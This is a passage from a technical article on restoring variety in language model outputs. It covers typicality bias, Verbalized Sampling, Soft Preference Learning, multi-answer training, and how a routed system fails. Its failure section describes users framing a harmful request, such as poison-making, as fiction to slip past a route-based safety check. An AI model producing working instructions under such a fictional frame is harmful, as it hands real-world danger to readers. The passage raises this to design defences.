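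Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real usefulness, $\pi_0$ is the base model, and $w$ measures the preference for typical text. Zhang and colleagues estimated $w$ from 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The more typical reply tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with $w$ at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. Some of this preference may be good judgement rather than bias, because clear writing is often both typical and helpful.

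Training then raises each base probability to the power $1 + w/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. For example, two equally good jokes might have base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If $w$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the power is 3 and the probabilities become 0.77 and 0.23. The preference for typical text breaks ties, so it matters most when many replies are equally good.

Verbalized Sampling works around this with a prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. A request for one joke gets the most typical joke, but even a model that favors typical replies answers a request for a distribution with a varied set, which can resemble the base model's own distribution. When asked directly to name US states, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas. With the new prompt, the stated probabilities came close to how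 often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

On poems, stories and jokes, the method increased variety 1.6 to 2.1 times and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and larger models gained more. For less typical replies, users can ask the model for only those with a probability below, say, 0.10. Asking for too many replies at once lowered their quality.

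Zhang and colleagues also tested commonsense reasoning and safety, and report no loss of either. A commonsense test doesn't show whether five stories about Waterloo would all have the right dates, so the claim checks are still necessary. The probability attached to a joke describes how typical the joke is, so a system should not treat it as the chance that a factual answer is right.

The probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with simply asking for all the answers to questions that have many. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% for the simple request and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The questions did not ask for stories, but an operator should still try "Give me five different ideas" before a more complex prompt.

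### Preference training that keeps variety

A developer who controls training can also change the objective. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trace the loss of variety to the KL penalty. The penalty does two jobs, rewarding entropy and keeping the model's replies close to what the starting model would write, and standard training gives both the same weight. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, separates them:

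$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi, \pi_0)$$

The last term is a cross-entropy, the average surprisal of the new model's replies under the starting model. Raising $\alpha$ increases variety without changing the weight on staying close to the starting model.

Consider two replies that the starting model gives equally often, where 80% of people prefer the first. The ideal trained model would choose between them as follows:

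| Weight on entropy, $\alpha$ | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training with $\beta = 0.1$) | 99.9999% | 0.0001% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |

Standard training turns a clear majority into near certainty. At $\alpha = 1$, the model's choices match people's.

Soft Preference Learning works like a higher temperature applied to whole replies, and the best replies remain the most probable. Raising the ordinary temperature makes odd tokens more likely at every step. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained in the standard way for stories about a doctor, it kept using the same name and family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4, it produced new names but also fragments of computer code. Soft Preference Learning produced similar variety with far less damage to the text. It also improved the calibration of token probabilities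 on two multiple-choice tests, at similar accuracy.

Raising $\alpha$ increased variety but lowered quality, though the text rarely became nonsense. Standard training did best on easy and medium mathematics problems. The new method did better on hard problems with many attempts, by 10% on the hardest GSM8K problems with 128 attempts each. Matching people's choices is also a poor goal for facts, because if 20% of raters preferred a reply with the wrong date, a model trained with $\alpha = 1$ would learn to give the wrong date too often. The method changes only preference training, so it may not restore variety that a model lost earlier, when it learned to imitate example replies.

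### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to write several different answers in one reply. It earns a point for each right answer. In a second version, it also states a confidence for each and loses the average squared error, which extends RLCR to sets. For example, a model might suggest tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If only tuberculosis is right, the reward is

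$$1 - \frac{0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2}{3} = 0.82$$

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers, and compared it with models that they trained to give one answer and sampled three times.

| Task and training | Right answers per set | Tokens per set | Accuracy of one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, one answer | 0.62 | 1,191 | 50% |
| Diagnosis, three answers | 0.79 | 677 | 42% |
| Diagnosis, one answer with confidence | 0.65 | 1,378 | 55% |
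| Diagnosis, three answers with confidences | 0.77 | 510 | 43% |
| Coding, one answer | 0.98 | 512 | 29% |
| Coding, three answers | 1.35 | 235 | 49% |

For the three-answer models, the last column gives the accuracy of the first answer in the set. The model trained to give three answers gave more correct diagnoses with about half the tokens, but its first answer was less accurate. A doctor who wants a list of possibilities to rule out would prefer this model, while someone who will act on the first suggestion would not. On coding, training for three answers improved every measure.

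On questions with one right answer and missing information, the model also tended to give its three answers confidences that added up to 1, even though all three were usually wrong. Its calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model. A builder should therefore keep to one answer for the ibuprofen question.

Puri and colleagues didn't test their method on creative writing. Their reward needs a list of right answers, so for stories a developer would have to replace that reward with a judge of quality and a way to tell plots apart. Other methods reward variety directly. *PRISM* (2026) lists rewards for rare outcomes, bonuses for differences in wording or meaning, and bonuses for answers the model has rarely tried.

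### How the system fails

The router can misclassify a request. "Give me three quotations about courage from Roman generals" looks like a writing prompt, but the user probably wants real quotations. Suppose 700 of 1,000 requests are factual, the router sends 5% of those (35) to the creative settings, and the model gets 20% of the 35 wrong. Seven wrong answers then reach users without a factual check. If the router sends a creative request to the factual settings, the system may decline to write a story or cut it short. Builders can find both kinds of mistake by reading a random sample of requests from each route. Leaving claim checks on is safer when the router is unsure.

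A user can present a harmful request as fiction, for example by asking for a scene in which a character teaches an apprentice to make a poison. The router correctly classifies this as fiction, so the safety check can't depend on the route. It should test whether the text would work as instructions outside the story. Asking for several drafts increases the risk. If each draft has a 1% chance of containing something dangerous, the chance that at least one of five does is about 5%, assuming they are independent. The system has to check every draft, including those the user won't see.

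Variety can also rise without quality. The usual sign is that the number of different outputs grows while readers' ratings fall. The count itself can mislead. Puri and colleagues present three programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits, and describe them as correct and structurally different. However, two of them use the same method, and the third treats zero as having no digits, so it would wrongly report that 0 and 5 have different numbers of digits. Counting distinct methods among only the fully correct programs would give one. For stories, the equivalent is to discard the drafts that readers reject before counting plots.

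Creative settings can also produce invented facts that readers take for real ones, such as a false date in a historical novel or a made-up law in a satirical essay. Ordinary factual tests miss these errors because they use the factual settings. A builder can find them by collecting creative replies, marking every claim the user would expect to be true, and counting how many are false. After running the claim checks, the builder can count again to see how many errors remain, and have readers compare the replies before and after to see whether the corrections damaged the writing.
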